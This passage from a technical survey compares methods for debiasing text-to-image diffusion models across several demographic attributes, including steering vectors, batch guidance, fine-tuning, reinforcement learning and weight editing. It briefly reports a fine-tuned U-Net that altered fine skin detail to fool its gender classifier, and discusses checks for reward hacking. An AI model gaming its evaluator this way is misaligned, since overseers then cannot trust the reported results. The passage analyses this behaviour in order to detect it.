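1. The program chooses a target, such as "male", and looks up one learned vector $c_l$ for each chosen layer $l$.
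2. The model starts a denoising step and processes text and image together until it reaches the first chosen layer, which outputs image features $h_l$.
3. The program adds the vector with strength $\alpha$:
$$\hat h_l = h_l + \alpha c_l$$
4. It then shrinks the result to the original length:
$$\tilde h_l = \frac{\lVert h_l\rVert}{\lVert \hat h_l\rVert}\,\hat h_l$$
5. The model continues with $\tilde h_l$, and the program repeats the addition at the other chosen layers. It never changes the text features directly.
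6. After the first 30% of the denoising time, steering stops and the model finishes the picture normally.

In Stable Diffusion 3, the program applies the steering shift to both the prompted and the unprompted prediction. If only the prompted prediction shifted, guidance at scale $s$ would turn a shift of $\delta$ into $s\delta$. If both shift equally, the difference between them stays the same and the final shift is $\delta$, so changing the guidance scale has less effect on how strongly the method steers.

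The vectors come from pairs of prompts that name the same occupation but differ in gender or race. Each vector is trained to bring the features at the chosen layers and the final prediction close to those of the other prompt. Training also penalises long vectors, because they tend to pick up incidental differences such as lighting. This training seems essential. When Chen and colleagues instead subtracted one prompt's features from the other's, the fairness scores on Stable Diffusion 3 stayed close to those of the unmodified model.

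Because step 4 rescales the features to their original length, each added attribute weakens both the original signal and the other attributes' pushes. Suppose the features have length 10, and the attribute vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to the features and to each other. One push of strength 7 increases the total length to 12.2, so rescaling keeps 82% of the original signal. A second push of strength 5 increases the length to 13.2, so rescaling keeps only 76%, and the first push's rescaled strength falls from 5.7 to 5.3. With five pushes of strength 5, the original signal, which carries the nurse, the uniform and the ward, falls to two-thirds of its strength.

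Chen and colleagues steered FLUX.1-dev at a strength of 7.0 to correct gender alone, 5.0 to correct race alone and 2.0 to correct both together. Overlap between the two directions can't fully explain the drop to 2.0, which is 29% of the gender strength and 40% of the race strength. Even if the two vectors were equally long and pointed in exactly the same direction, halving both strengths would be enough.

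The comparison would be misleading if the combined vectors were longer to begin with, as they might be if Chen and colleagues trained one vector for each gender–race group. They don't say whether they did that or added separate gender and race vectors. The choice affects how the method scales, because gender, race and age together need nine vectors per layer if separate vectors are added and 24 if each group has its own.

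At these strengths, $F$ for gender and race combined rose from 0.135 to 0.556 on FLUX.1-dev, close to the 0.600 for gender alone and above the 0.489 for race alone. On Stable Diffusion 3, where the strength was 3.0 throughout, the joint score was 0.494, lower than the single-attribute scores of 0.597 and 0.656. Joint correction also lowered image quality on that model from 0.749 to 0.670, while either single correction left it above 0.73.

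Chen and colleagues also tried other strengths on Stable Diffusion 3. These are their fairness scores:

| Strength | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.467 | 0.396 | 0.414 |
| Normal | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.494 |
| High | 0.621 | 0.598 | 0.336 |

Increasing the strength further slightly improved the balance for gender alone. For the two attributes combined, it made the balance worse than at the low setting and reduced image quality to 0.551. The classifier may have had trouble labelling damaged faces, or the strongest component may have outweighed the others. Either way, the range of usable strengths appears to narrow when a method corrects two attributes, and nobody has measured this range for FairFlow with three.

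### EquiSteer with four attributes

EquiSteer, from Gaintseva and colleagues, handles four attributes in one generation: gender, race, age and body type. It clears an attribute's existing signal from the cross-attention output before adding the chosen value. It sets the strength of the addition separately for each value, layer and step, using the average signal measured on prompts that name the value, such as "a male doctor". It processes multiple attributes one after another inside every cross-attention layer.

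The order could matter if the directions overlap. In the earlier example, "male" and "old" have a cosine of 0.3. Suppose the program handles gender first and uses a strength of 1 for each attribute. Clearing the age signal then reduces the "male" strength from 1 to 0.91. Adding "old" raises it to 1.21, while adding the opposite direction for "young" lowers it to 0.61. Age, which the program handles last, ends up at exactly the intended strength in both cases.

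The results don't show an obvious penalty of this sort. The table gives the average gap between a value's share and an equal share, for eight professions. The worst possible gap is 0.50 for two genders, 0.32 for five races and 0.44 for three ages or body types. The unmodified figures come from the joint test.

| Model | Attribute | Unmodified | Corrected alone | All four corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
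| SDXL | Gender | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.012 |
| SDXL | Race | 0.192 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| SDXL | Age | 0.276 | 0.115 | 0.158 |
| SDXL | Body type | 0.317 | 0.220 | 0.162 |
| SANA | Gender | 0.473 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| SANA | Race | 0.237 | 0.039 | 0.111 |
| SANA | Age | 0.387 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| SANA | Body type | 0.391 | 0.231 | 0.178 |

Five of the eight gaps were smaller when EquiSteer corrected all four attributes than when it corrected only one. Gender came out within about a percentage point of even. Removing the race, age and body type signals may also remove some leftover gender signal, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The clearest loss was for race on SANA, where the gap nearly tripled. Part of that increase may come from a change in the measurement, since the unmodified model's race gap also differed between the two tests (0.178 and 0.237).

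So balancing four attributes is feasible, at least when each is considered separately. The table doesn't show whether the 90 combinations are balanced too, because it covers only marginal distributions. The program samples each attribute separately and doesn't check whether the model realises every combination equally well. If the model drew most heavy people as old men whatever the program had specified, the four marginal gaps would reveal only part of the problem.

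Gaintseva and colleagues scored these attributes with CLIP, which did badly on age in Luo and colleagues' test. Gaintseva's group therefore had two people label 600 images, used those labels to validate GPT-4o as a judge, and rescored the results with it. The improvements were at least as large as under CLIP for every attribute they evaluated. This is stronger support than most of these methods have, though the check again covers the separate attributes and not the groups.

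EquiSteer is also designed to skip any attribute that the prompt already specifies. To detect these attributes, it measures how strongly one cross-attention layer responds to each attribute value's direction at the first denoising step. If a response exceeds a threshold, EquiSteer treats the attribute as specified. The threshold is halfway between the average response to prompts that name the value and the average response to prompts that don't.

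An ablation on gender in Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows why this check is necessary:

| Version | Gap on neutral prompts | Men when the prompt says "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Add the chosen value | 0.165 | 88% |
| Clear the old signal, then add | 0.095 | 73% |
| Check the prompt, clear, then add | 0.051 | 99.5% |

Clearing the signal improved the balance but overrode the user's request in more than a quarter of the "male" prompts. Adding the check improved both the balance and the override rate.

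A separate check for each attribute suits prompts that specify some attributes but not others. For "an elderly nurse", the program can steer gender and race without steering age. However, a push towards "male" can still shift the nurse's age if the gender and age directions overlap. The check also applies to the whole image, so it can't treat two people in one picture differently. On prompts with several subjects, EquiSteer cut SANA's gender gap by only 48%, compared with 79% on the standard prompt.

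### Steering a whole batch

Parihar, Bhat and colleagues took the other approach in *Balancing Act* (2024). According to Jiang and colleagues, a small network called an attribute distribution predictor estimates the attribute shares from the U-Net's internal features, and the method uses those estimates to guide generation towards a target distribution. The predictor learns from existing classifiers' labels.

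A basic step of this kind of guidance works on $N$ images together. Let $h_i$ be the internal features of image $i$, $f(h_i)$ the predicted probability that it shows a man, and $q$ the target share:

$$\hat p = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f(h_i), \qquad L = (\hat p - q)^2, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i - \gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

The program averages the predictions, measures how far the average is from the target, and nudges every image in the direction that reduces that distance. The factor $\gamma$ sets the size of the nudge. The model then completes the denoising step with the changed features, and the cycle repeats.

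Four images of doctors might have predicted probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of showing a man. Their average is 0.79, so guidance pushes all four towards "woman", but not equally. For a standard predictor that outputs probabilities, the push is proportional to $f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the predicted probability. This is 0.05 for the first image and 0.25 for the last, so the last image moves about five times as much, even though it was never assigned to be a woman.

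The same factor, $f(1-f)$, also weakens the correction when every image shows the same gender, as with the all-female nurses from Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the predictor gives each nurse a 1% chance of being a man, $f(1-f)$ is about 0.01, so the most biased batches get the weakest correction. Replacing the squared error with a Kullback–Leibler divergence fixes this, because its gradient contains the factor $1/(\hat p(1-\hat p))$, which cancels $f(1-f)$ when all the images are alike.

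With several attributes, the choice of $L$ determines what kind of balance the method can reach. A sum of separate losses for gender, race and age targets only the three marginal distributions. If each attribute had two values, a batch split evenly between young White women and old Black men would meet all three targets. Gaintseva and colleagues say *Balancing Act* works towards balanced marginals. To aim for joint balance, the program could multiply each image's predicted probabilities for gender, race and age, then average the products over the batch. This estimates the shares of all 24 groups without a separate predictor for each.

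The batch would still need at least one image per group to show every group, so 24 groups would need 24 images in memory together, and 144 groups would need 144. Eight images can satisfy the formula for 24 groups without showing them all, if each face is ambiguous enough to count as a fraction of several groups. To avoid holding a large batch in memory, a program could keep a running tally over smaller batches.

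Batch guidance has an advantage when attributes interfere, because the predictor assesses the images again at every guided step. If a push towards women also makes the batch younger, the age loss grows and the next push corrects it. FairGen, RespoDiff and FairFlow apply adjustments prepared beforehand without checking the result, so any spillover remains unless someone has tuned the strengths to prevent it. How much the feedback helps depends on the predictor, since guidance can only correct spillovers that the predictor detects.

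Published tests of *Balancing Act* disagree about how well it works. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Jiang and colleagues found that it cut the gender distance from 0.424 to 0.118 (equivalent to going from an 80–20 split to 58–42). When it corrected gender and race together, the distance fell from 0.214 to 0.130. Sreelatha and colleagues used the released models on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found much less improvement, with gender imbalance falling from 0.68 to 0.57 (about 84–16 to 78–22) and race imbalance from 0.56 to 0.45. Sreelatha and colleagues averaged over professions, whereas Jiang and colleagues may have pooled them, and this difference alone could explain much of the disagreement. Gaintseva and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to the guidance strength.

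Batch size limits where such a method can be used. A service that returns four pictures per request can balance gender within them, but not 24 groups. With a single picture, only a face that the predictor can't classify as male or female exactly meets an equal target for men and women.

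## Fine-tuning and weight editing with several attributes

Most of the methods described so far pick a group for each image, then name it in the prompt or steer towards it. A fine-tuned or edited model skips this step and runs at its usual speed. When the user types "a photo of a doctor", the random starting noise has to determine whether the doctor is an older Black woman or a young Asian man. The weights encode the target distribution, so changing the target requires training again.

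When the target is an equal share of images for each group, no single image can violate it, so the training signal has to come from a batch large enough to show which groups are missing.

### The distributional alignment loss

Shen and colleagues use the shares in a batch to work out a target for each image. Their distributional alignment loss works as follows:

1. The model in training generates $N$ images from one prompt.
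2. A face detector finds the largest face in each image, and an attribute classifier estimates the probability that it belongs to each group.
3. The program draws $N$ labels independently from the target distribution.
4. It gives each image one label, in the way that requires the least total change:
$$\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p^{(i)} - u^{(\sigma_i)} \rVert$$
Here $p^{(i)}$ lists the group probabilities of image $i$, each label $u$ has a 1 for its own group and a 0 for the others, and $\sigma$ runs over all pairings of images with labels.
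5. It averages over many draws of labels, to find how often each image would receive each group.
6. An image's most frequent group becomes its target, and the frequency counts as the confidence. Images below a confidence threshold drop out of the loss.
7. Training reduces the cross-entropy, which is $-\ln$ of the classifier's probability for the target group, summed over the remaining images and divided by $N$.

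Take the four doctors from the batch-steering example, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 of showing a man. With an equal target, drawing the labels amounts to four coin tosses. The cheapest pairing gives any "woman" labels to the least male-looking images first. The last image therefore becomes a woman unless all four tosses come up "man", while the first does so only if all four come up "woman":

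| Probability of "man" | How often the label is "woman" | Target | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1/16 | Man | 94% |
| 0.90 | 5/16 | Man | 69% |
| 0.80 | 11/16 | Woman | 69% |
| 0.50 | 15/16 | Woman | 94% |

Shen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for gender, so only the first and last images count towards the loss, which is $(-\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.5)/4 \approx 0.19$. The last image contributes 93% of it. This loss turns the ambiguous doctor into a woman and keeps the clearest man as he is, whereas batch steering would push all four doctors towards "woman". In a batch of 24, the size used for gender, 20 images would pass the threshold and the four in the middle would drop out.

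The loss also works when a model draws only one gender. If all four doctors had a 0.99 probability of being men, the least male-looking one would still have "woman" as its target. The gradient at the classifier's output would be 0.99 out of a possible 1, whereas the gradient from the squared-error version of batch steering would nearly vanish.

Shen and colleagues advise against the simpler design of fixing the labels at two men and two women, because it requires an exact split in every small batch and ignores how sensitive the pairing is. If the two middle images had probabilities of 0.81 and 0.80, a fixed split would assign them opposite labels with full confidence, while random labels would leave both out.

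To protect the images, one further loss term compares each image with the original model's image from the same noise, and another compares each face with real photographs. The weight on keeping a face the same drops to 4% of its full value when the person's gender has to change and, in the joint experiment, to 18% when their race has to change.

When a model is trained on finished images, the exact gradient runs back through every denoising step and multiplies factors from all of them, so it grows out of control. In a test with this gradient, the training loss hadn't fallen after 1,000 iterations. Shen and colleagues' adjusted gradient treats the noisy image that enters each step as fixed and gives every step the same weight, which made training work.

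### Batches have to grow with the number of groups

Exact averaging over the labels is practical only for a few groups. With two genders and 24 images, only the number of "woman" labels matters, so there are 25 cases. With eight groups and 32 images, there are about 15 million possible sets of labels, and with 16 groups and 40 images, about 12 trillion. Each set needs its own pairing, so the program has to estimate the average from a random sample.

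Batch size is a harder limit, because an image can't receive a label that the draw doesn't contain. The table shows how often 32 labels would miss a particular group, assuming equal shares, and how large a batch would need to be to miss it as rarely as with eight groups:

| Groups | Draws of 32 labels that miss a given group | Highest possible confidence | Batch needed to match eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|
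| 8 | 1.4% | 99% | 32 |
| 24 | 26% | 74% | about 100 |
| 144 | 80% | 20% | about 610 |

For gender and race together, Shen and colleagues used 32 images and lowered the threshold to 0.6. With 144 groups and the same settings, no image could pass the threshold, so the alignment loss would be zero however biased the model was. Lowering the threshold further would let in targets determined mostly by chance. Larger batches need a lot of compute, since training with 32 images already took about 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

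### Adding age to gender and race

Balancing gender and race had a side effect on age, which the training did not control. Shen and colleagues then trained another model with a target of 75% young and 25% old people. They used 40 images per batch and about 56 hours on the same hardware. The first three columns give the pairwise score, where lower is better:

| Model | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined | Old people |
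|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 20.2% ± 26.3 |
| Gender and race balanced | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 14.7% ± 21.6 |
| Age target added | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 24.8% ± 9.1 |

The share of old people first fell from 20.2% to 14.7%, plausibly because most of the original model's old people were White men and the groups that replaced them came out younger. The fall could also be partly chance. Given how much the shares varied among the 50 occupations, it would be significant at the 5% level only if the old and new shares had a correlation above about 0.67 across occupations. That seems likely, since both models should produce older faces for an occupation such as "senator", but the published averages aren't enough to confirm it.

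The age target raised the share to 24.8% without harming the balance of gender or race. Similarity to the prompt fell only from 0.39 to 0.38. The spread across occupations also narrowed, from 21.6 to 9.1 percentage points. If each occupation had 160 test images, chance alone would produce a spread of 3.4 points, so real differences between occupations remained.

The target of 25% old faces applied within each combination of gender and race. This was necessary because training pairs labels with images in the way that requires the least change. If "old" labels could go to any image, they would go to the faces that already looked oldest. If those were mostly White men, training would make that group older still and leave the others young. Two of the eight gender–race groups could then supply all the old people. Applying the target within each group means that a quarter of the Indian women, for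 example, must also be old.

The condition also leaves few images for each group. A batch of 40 has five images per combination of gender and race, of which an average of 1.25 should be old. If the program draws its labels over all 16 groups, 28% of draws contain no old Black woman. No image could then be assigned that target with more than 72% confidence, which is just above the experiment's threshold of 70%. A third age band or a few more race categories would have required a larger batch or a lower threshold.

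### Prompts outside the training set

A fine-tuned model learns its balance from particular prompts, and those used by Shen and colleagues all followed the pattern "a photo of the face of a {occupation}, a person". On prompts with this pattern, fine-tuning for gender and race improved the combined score from 0.21 to 0.06. On 40 freely worded prompts, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the score improved only from 0.19 to 0.14. Race accounts for much of the difference, since its score on the freely worded prompts improved only from 0.39 to 0.30.

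For a prompt about a painting of a woman, the model generated more Asian women than before but not more Black or Indian women. A joint correction can therefore carry over only partly to new wording.

Training on more kinds of prompts helps. When Shen and colleagues mixed occupations with sports, styled scenes and personal descriptions, the combined score for sports fell from 0.19 to 0.08. Occupations did slightly worse than with a model trained only on them, with a combined score of 0.07 instead of 0.06 and a gender score of 0.23 instead of 0.16. The mixed training also seemed to produce more faces that blended male and female features.

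### Five soft tokens, and a U-Net that fooled the classifier

How much of the model has to change? Shen and colleagues compared four options, for gender only. "Similarity" is the DINO score between each image and the original model's image from the same noise:

| What they trained | Gender score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | – |
| Five soft tokens | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.70 |
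| U-Net | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Text encoder and U-Net | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Training the five soft tokens, which contain only 3,840 numbers, works nearly as well as training the text encoder. The tokens are the same for every image, so they can't specify a gender. Instead, they must move the prompt to a point where the starting noise determines which gender appears. With two genders, that point lies somewhere between "man" and "woman", but with 24 groups it would have to be balanced in 23 independent respects. It is unknown whether five tokens are enough for that, because the joint experiments trained the text encoder.

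The U-Net row's apparent advantage, good balance with the least change to the pictures, is suspicious because turning a man into a woman ought to change the picture noticeably. For some of this model's faces, the classifier's gender label differed from a human viewer's. The training had altered skin texture and other fine detail enough to change the classifier's label without changing the gender the viewer saw. Scoring with a separate classifier didn't prevent this, perhaps because two classifiers trained for the same task pick up similar cues.

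Fine-tuning the text encoder leaves less room to exploit classifier errors, because the encoder changes the description the U-Net receives and can't adjust pixels directly. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the text encoder first. Their test covered only gender, the easiest attribute to classify. Adding race and age to the loss gives a U-Net more classifier errors to exploit, so the advice probably matters more when correcting all three attributes together.

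### Training with Multi-Group Proportional Representation

Jung and colleagues train the model to directly minimize MPR, which measures the largest gap between generated and reference images over a family of functions. Each function can represent one attribute or a combination of attributes, so the loss doesn't need a separate term for every group.

Reducing the largest gap runs into a problem of its own. If gender has the largest gap, an update improves gender. Race may then have the largest gap, and the next updates can undo the progress on gender. Jung and colleagues saw this happen. A reliable estimate of MPR also needs many more images than fit into one update. They solved both problems by keeping a memory:

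1. The model generates eight new images and adds them to a store of the latest 32.
2. The program finds the function with the largest gap between the stored images and FairFace, the balanced face collection.
3. It adds this function to a store of the latest 32 functions.
4. The update reduces the sum of the gaps over all stored functions, so earlier problems still count.

A penalty for drifting from the original images, with weight $\lambda$, completes the loss. Jung and colleagues trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA for 10,000 updates and tested seven professions:

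| Method | MPR, gender | MPR, gender, age and race | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.18 | 1.89 | 0.31 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Training with MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

ITI-GEN is the fairest comparison because it also received all three attributes, while the other methods in the test corrected only gender. Jung and colleagues describe one set of classifiers, so they probably used the same ones for training and scoring, which would favour their own method.

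The last MPR column may reveal less about combinations of attributes than it appears to. Jung and colleagues don't state which functions they used to compute these scores. The 1.18 for gender is too high for decision trees, but linear functions could produce it. If "man" and "woman" are separate labels coded as −1 or 1, an all-male set scores 1.41 against an even reference, and 1.18 corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8. If they did use linear functions, which reflect only marginal distributions, the fall from 1.89 to 0.25 shows that gender, age and race each moved close to the reference, but not whether old Black women, for example, appeared as often as they should.

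Two genders, two ages and seven races make 28 groups, so the 32 stored images contain about one person per group. These are enough images to detect an excess of men, but far too few to estimate the share of old Black women.

Jung and colleagues also varied the drift penalty. They write that a larger $\lambda$ lowers MPR, but their table shows the opposite. As $\lambda$ rose from about 0.35 to 1, MPR for the three attributes rose from 0.235 to 0.335, while the match with the prompt improved from 0.292 to 0.306. The table is more believable, since a stronger penalty for drifting from the original images should preserve more of the original bias.

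### Fair-GRPO: group shares as a reward

Reinforcement learning can train a model without a gradient from the classifier. It treats each denoising step as a random choice and makes the choices that led to well-rewarded images more likely. *HoloFair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies it to gender, three age bands and five race categories in a method called Fair-GRPO. GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation, where a "group" is a set of outputs for the same prompt, not a demographic group.

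For each prompt, the model generates $N$ images and a classifier labels them. If $N_k$ of the images have value $k$ of an attribute, each of those images earns

$$r(k) = \ln\frac{N - N_k}{N_k},$$

with a small constant added to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. For attributes with more than two values, the program subtracts the average over the values, so that an even split gives zero. It limits each reward to between −5 and 5, then adds up the weighted rewards for gender, age and race.

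Suppose 20 of 24 images show men and four show women. Each image of a man gets a reward of $\ln(4/20) = -1.61$, and each image of a woman gets 1.61. The program subtracts the running average reward for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If the running average equals this batch's average, −1.07, the men's rewards are 0.54 below it and the women's are 2.68 above it before the division. Each image of a woman therefore has five times the influence of each image of a man. A penalty keeps the model close to its original version, and a limit on the size of each update prevents sudden changes.

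Each new attribute adds only one term to the reward. Gender, age and race have ten values in total, and a moderate batch can contain several images of each. Their 30 combinations would require a much larger batch, because with 24 images most combinations would appear once or not at all, which is too few to learn much about the model.

Rewarding each attribute separately does not ensure that combinations of attributes are balanced, however. A batch of 30 images might contain ten young women, five middle-aged women, five middle-aged men and ten elderly men. Men and women are equally common, as are the three age groups, so every gender and age reward is zero and the model has no incentive to generate elderly women. If women and elderly people were both rare in the batch, an image of an elderly woman would earn two bonuses, so the reward would favour that combination. This incentive disappears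 once gender and age are each balanced, even if their combinations are not.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained LoRA weights for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a transformer, on 10,000 neutral prompts, and tested the rewards separately and together. Their score, MGBI, uses entropy to measure how evenly each attribute is distributed, from 0 when only one value appears to 1 when all values appear equally often. It combines gender, age and race by taking the cube root of the product of their entropies. The score covers both neutral prompts and loaded ones such as "an aggressive person", and emphasizes the loaded words that give the least even results.

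| Rewards used | MGBI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.521 |
| Gender | 0.630 |
| Age | 0.581 |
| Race | 0.591 |
| All three | 0.677 |

The paper attributes the joint result to a "synergistic contribution" of the rewards, but the rewards seem to have achieved less together than their separate gains would predict. Because the score multiplies the attributes, independent gains should multiply too. Gender alone improved the score by a factor of 1.21, age by 1.12 and race by 1.13, which together would give about 0.80, well above the actual 0.677. Perhaps each single reward also helped the other attributes, so that the gains overlapped, or perhaps joint training corrected each attribute less fully. Separate scores for the three attributes would distinguish these explanations. The calculation is approximate, since the worst loaded words may differ between models.

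Reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what its designers wanted, is a common risk in reinforcement learning. To check for it, Chen, Zhou and colleagues saved the model at several points in training and measured MGBI on prompts not used in training. Reward and MGBI rose together, with MGBI reaching about 0.67. A standard measure of image realism also improved.

This is good evidence that the model didn't merely memorise its training prompts, but weak evidence against the fault that Shen and colleagues found in their U-Net, because MGBI relies on labels from the same classifiers that set the reward. If the model learned to produce skin textures that these classifiers mislabel as old age, both curves would rise. The classifiers labelled all three attributes correctly for 89.7% of 518 test images, but those images came from unmodified models, which had not been trained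 on the classifiers' reward. Having people label images from the trained model would be a better test.

### Unified Concept Editing

Weight editing calculates new weights directly from a list of prompts, without training on generated images. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does this in the cross-attention layers, where a matrix $W$ turns each text vector $c$ into a key or a value. Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag (2024), in *MIST*, give its objective as

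$$\min_W \sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2.$$

The set $E$ contains the concepts to edit, and $v_i^*$ is the output that each should have from now on. For "CEO" it might be the old output for "female CEO". The set $P$ contains concepts whose outputs should stay the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in closed form:

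$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^* c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} W_{\text{old}}\, c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

(The second bracket needs an inverse, which exists only if the listed vectors cover every direction. Adding a small constant to its diagonal solves this.)

The list $P$ is necessary because similar words have similar vectors, so an edit to one also affects the others. If the vectors for "CEO" and "teacher" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, the smallest edit that shifts the output for "CEO" shifts the output for "teacher" by 80% as much. An edit that makes CEOs more female therefore does the same to teachers, who may have been mostly women already. Protecting "teacher" removes this side effect but makes the change to the matrix 1.67 times as large, which can disturb words on neither list. According to Yesiltepe and colleagues,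 UCE protects a list of 225 professions when it edits a profession such as "firefighter".

Protecting other professions doesn't separate gender from race within the edited profession. Each layer still has a single output for "CEO", and that output has to produce every group in the right share as the starting noise varies. The formula finds the weights for a chosen output, but it doesn't identify the output that would make a quarter of the CEOs Black and half of them women. Yesiltepe and colleagues cite warnings from UCE's developers that correcting one attribute can preserve bias in others, and that correcting several together creates dependencies that compound the bias. These warnings fit UCE's weak joint results in Shen and colleagues' test.

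### MIST

Yesiltepe and colleagues try to keep attributes separate by editing the model's response to only one text vector. CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so the vector for the end-of-prompt marker can contain information from every word before it. When they took this vector from "a woman with lipstick" and put it into the prompt "a woman", the lipstick appeared and the rest of the face hardly changed. The vector from "Asian male person with eyeglasses" changed gender, race and glasses together while preserving the picture's layout.

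MIST uses these vectors to edit the cross-attention weights. For each of $L$ guiding prompts, such as "a female nurse", it takes the end marker's vector and subtracts the one for the neutral prompt, "a nurse". With $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_L$ for the differences, it minimises

$$\lVert W\,[\Delta_1 \ \cdots \ \Delta_L] \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W_{\text{old}} \rVert^2.$$

MIST includes all the groups in one calculation, so the corrections don't have to be put in order. Correcting attributes one at a time would require rechecking the remaining ones after every few changes to the weights. At each iteration, MIST generates 200 images and labels them with CLIP, and it stops when the groups are about equally common.

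UCE moves "nurse" to a chosen output, whereas this objective makes the layer less sensitive to the difference between "nurse" and "female nurse". The paper sets $\lambda = 1/L$, where $L$ is the number of guiding prompts. If the differences are perpendicular and have length 1, fully minimising the objective would reduce the layer's response to each difference to $1/(L+1)$ of its original size, which is a half for one prompt and a ninth for eight. Stopping early limits this effect, but an edit for many groups could still weaken the model's response when a user explicitly asks for a female nurse.

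Yesiltepe and colleagues tested MIST on up to three attributes together in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The combinations included gender, race and age, as well as gender, race and eyeglasses, which make 24 groups with six race categories. They chart the groups' shares across 500 images for MIST and the unmodified model, and describe MIST's shares as uniform in most cases. They did not include another debiasing method in this comparison, explaining that none specifically addressed combinations, although Shen and colleagues had already published their joint fine-tuning.

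The sample sizes limit how precisely uniformity can be measured. With 24 equally likely groups, 500 images would contain about 21 of each, and chance alone would often put a group's share anywhere from 2.4% to 5.9%. The 200 images used to decide when to stop would contain about eight per group. CLIP is also used to encode the text, decide when to stop and score the final results. Yesiltepe and colleagues urge caution about the results for gender and race because of CLIP's known racial biases.

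Editing one profession with MIST usually changes images of other professions less than editing it with UCE does. The MIST paper compared images of unedited professions generated from the same noise before and after the edit. The average pixel difference for "CEO" was 55 with MIST and 100 with UCE, though UCE did slightly better for "farmer", with 91 against 95. These figures don't measure whether correcting the gender balance in images of nurses also changes the nurses' race or age. Testing that would require editing gender alone and then counting the other two attributes.

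## The three kinds of method compared on the same tests

Each additional attribute makes some part of a debiasing method grow. The table lists what one more attribute adds in the main designs.

| Method | Labels or reference images | Stored numbers | Computation per image | Training | Can the target change later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the prompt | None | None | A few words | None | Yes |
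| Learned tokens (ITI-GEN) | 25 pictures per value | 2,304 per value | None | Grows with the number of groups | Yes |
| Extra guidance terms (Fair Diffusion) | None | None | Two network runs per step | None | Yes |
| Steering vectors (FairFlow) | None | One vector per value or group at each chosen layer | Almost none | One run per value or group | Yes |
| Batch guidance (Balancing Act) | Labels for a predictor | One small predictor | Larger batches | One predictor | Yes |
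| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | A classifier for the attribute | None | None | Larger batches | Only by training again |
| Weight editing (MIST) | A classifier to check the result | None | None | More guiding prompts and test images | Only by editing again |

In the earlier example, the number of groups grows sixfold, from 24 to 144, while the number of attribute values grows by only about half. ITI-GEN's training time and the batch sizes for fine-tuning and batch guidance all depend on the number of groups.

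Chen and colleagues timed several methods on Stable Diffusion 3. FairFlow added 0.06 seconds to each generation, FairImagen 3.2 seconds and Fair Diffusion 6.0 seconds. If Fair Diffusion's 6.0 seconds covers one attribute and each attribute needs its own guidance term, three attributes would add 18 seconds.

*Debias Anything* describes a batch guidance method that avoids most of the growth in training as attributes are added. It trains one adapter per image model, which uses the network's internal state to estimate how an image–text model would encode the finished picture. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating the training images took 6.2 hours and training took 11 hours on one A100 processor. The same adapter was used for gender, age and race, with each value described in one sentence. The method still works on batches (100 images in these tests), so every group has to fit into a batch.

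Prompt methods have jointly balanced up to four attributes. In Gallo Fernández and colleagues' test, ordinary words with a negative prompt covered all 16 groups of gender, age, glasses and smile almost equally. Among the steering methods, EFA spread images evenly over 16 groups made from gender, race and age. EquiSteer and FairGen corrected four attributes in one generation, but EquiSteer's results cover each attribute separately and FairGen's score is unclear. Among the methods that change weights, the MIST paper reports shares for 24 groups made from three attributes. InterMit corrected five attributes in images of doctors, but one after another.

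### BiasIG: a small lead for prompts

Luo and colleagues ran three debiasing methods, none of them their own, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompts of their BiasIG benchmark. In the table, a higher benchmark score is better, as is a discrimination score closer to 50. For scale, the gender-split column shows the split that would get the same score if gender were the only attribute and the target were even.

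| Method | Benchmark score | Gender split with that score | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.64 | 96–4 | 64.03 |
| Fair Diffusion | 89.18 | 90–10 | 58.34 |
| Fine-tuning (Shen and colleagues) | 92.29 | 82–18 | 55.92 |
| PreciseDebias | 93.44 | 78–22 | 57.59 |

PreciseDebias, which rewrites the prompt with a language model, ranks first on the benchmark score. Its lead over fine-tuning is equivalent to a difference of about three percentage points in a gender split. Fine-tuning ranks first on the same benchmark's discrimination score.

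The benchmark score averages a separate result for each attribute, so it doesn't measure how attributes combine. If the targets were even, a set split equally between young White women and old Black men would get full marks for gender. It would lose points on age and race because it has no middle-aged or Asian people, but it would lose none for lacking combinations such as old Black women. PreciseDebias's score of 93.44 is therefore not evidence that it draws old Black women.

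The targets also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues take their targets for occupations from US labour statistics, whereas Shen and colleagues trained for equal shares of men and women, so fine-tuning can lose points for achieving its intended result. For an occupation that is 90% male, a model that draws men half the time scores 89.0 on gender, and one that draws only men scores 99.7.

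### FairFlow: gender and race on two transformers

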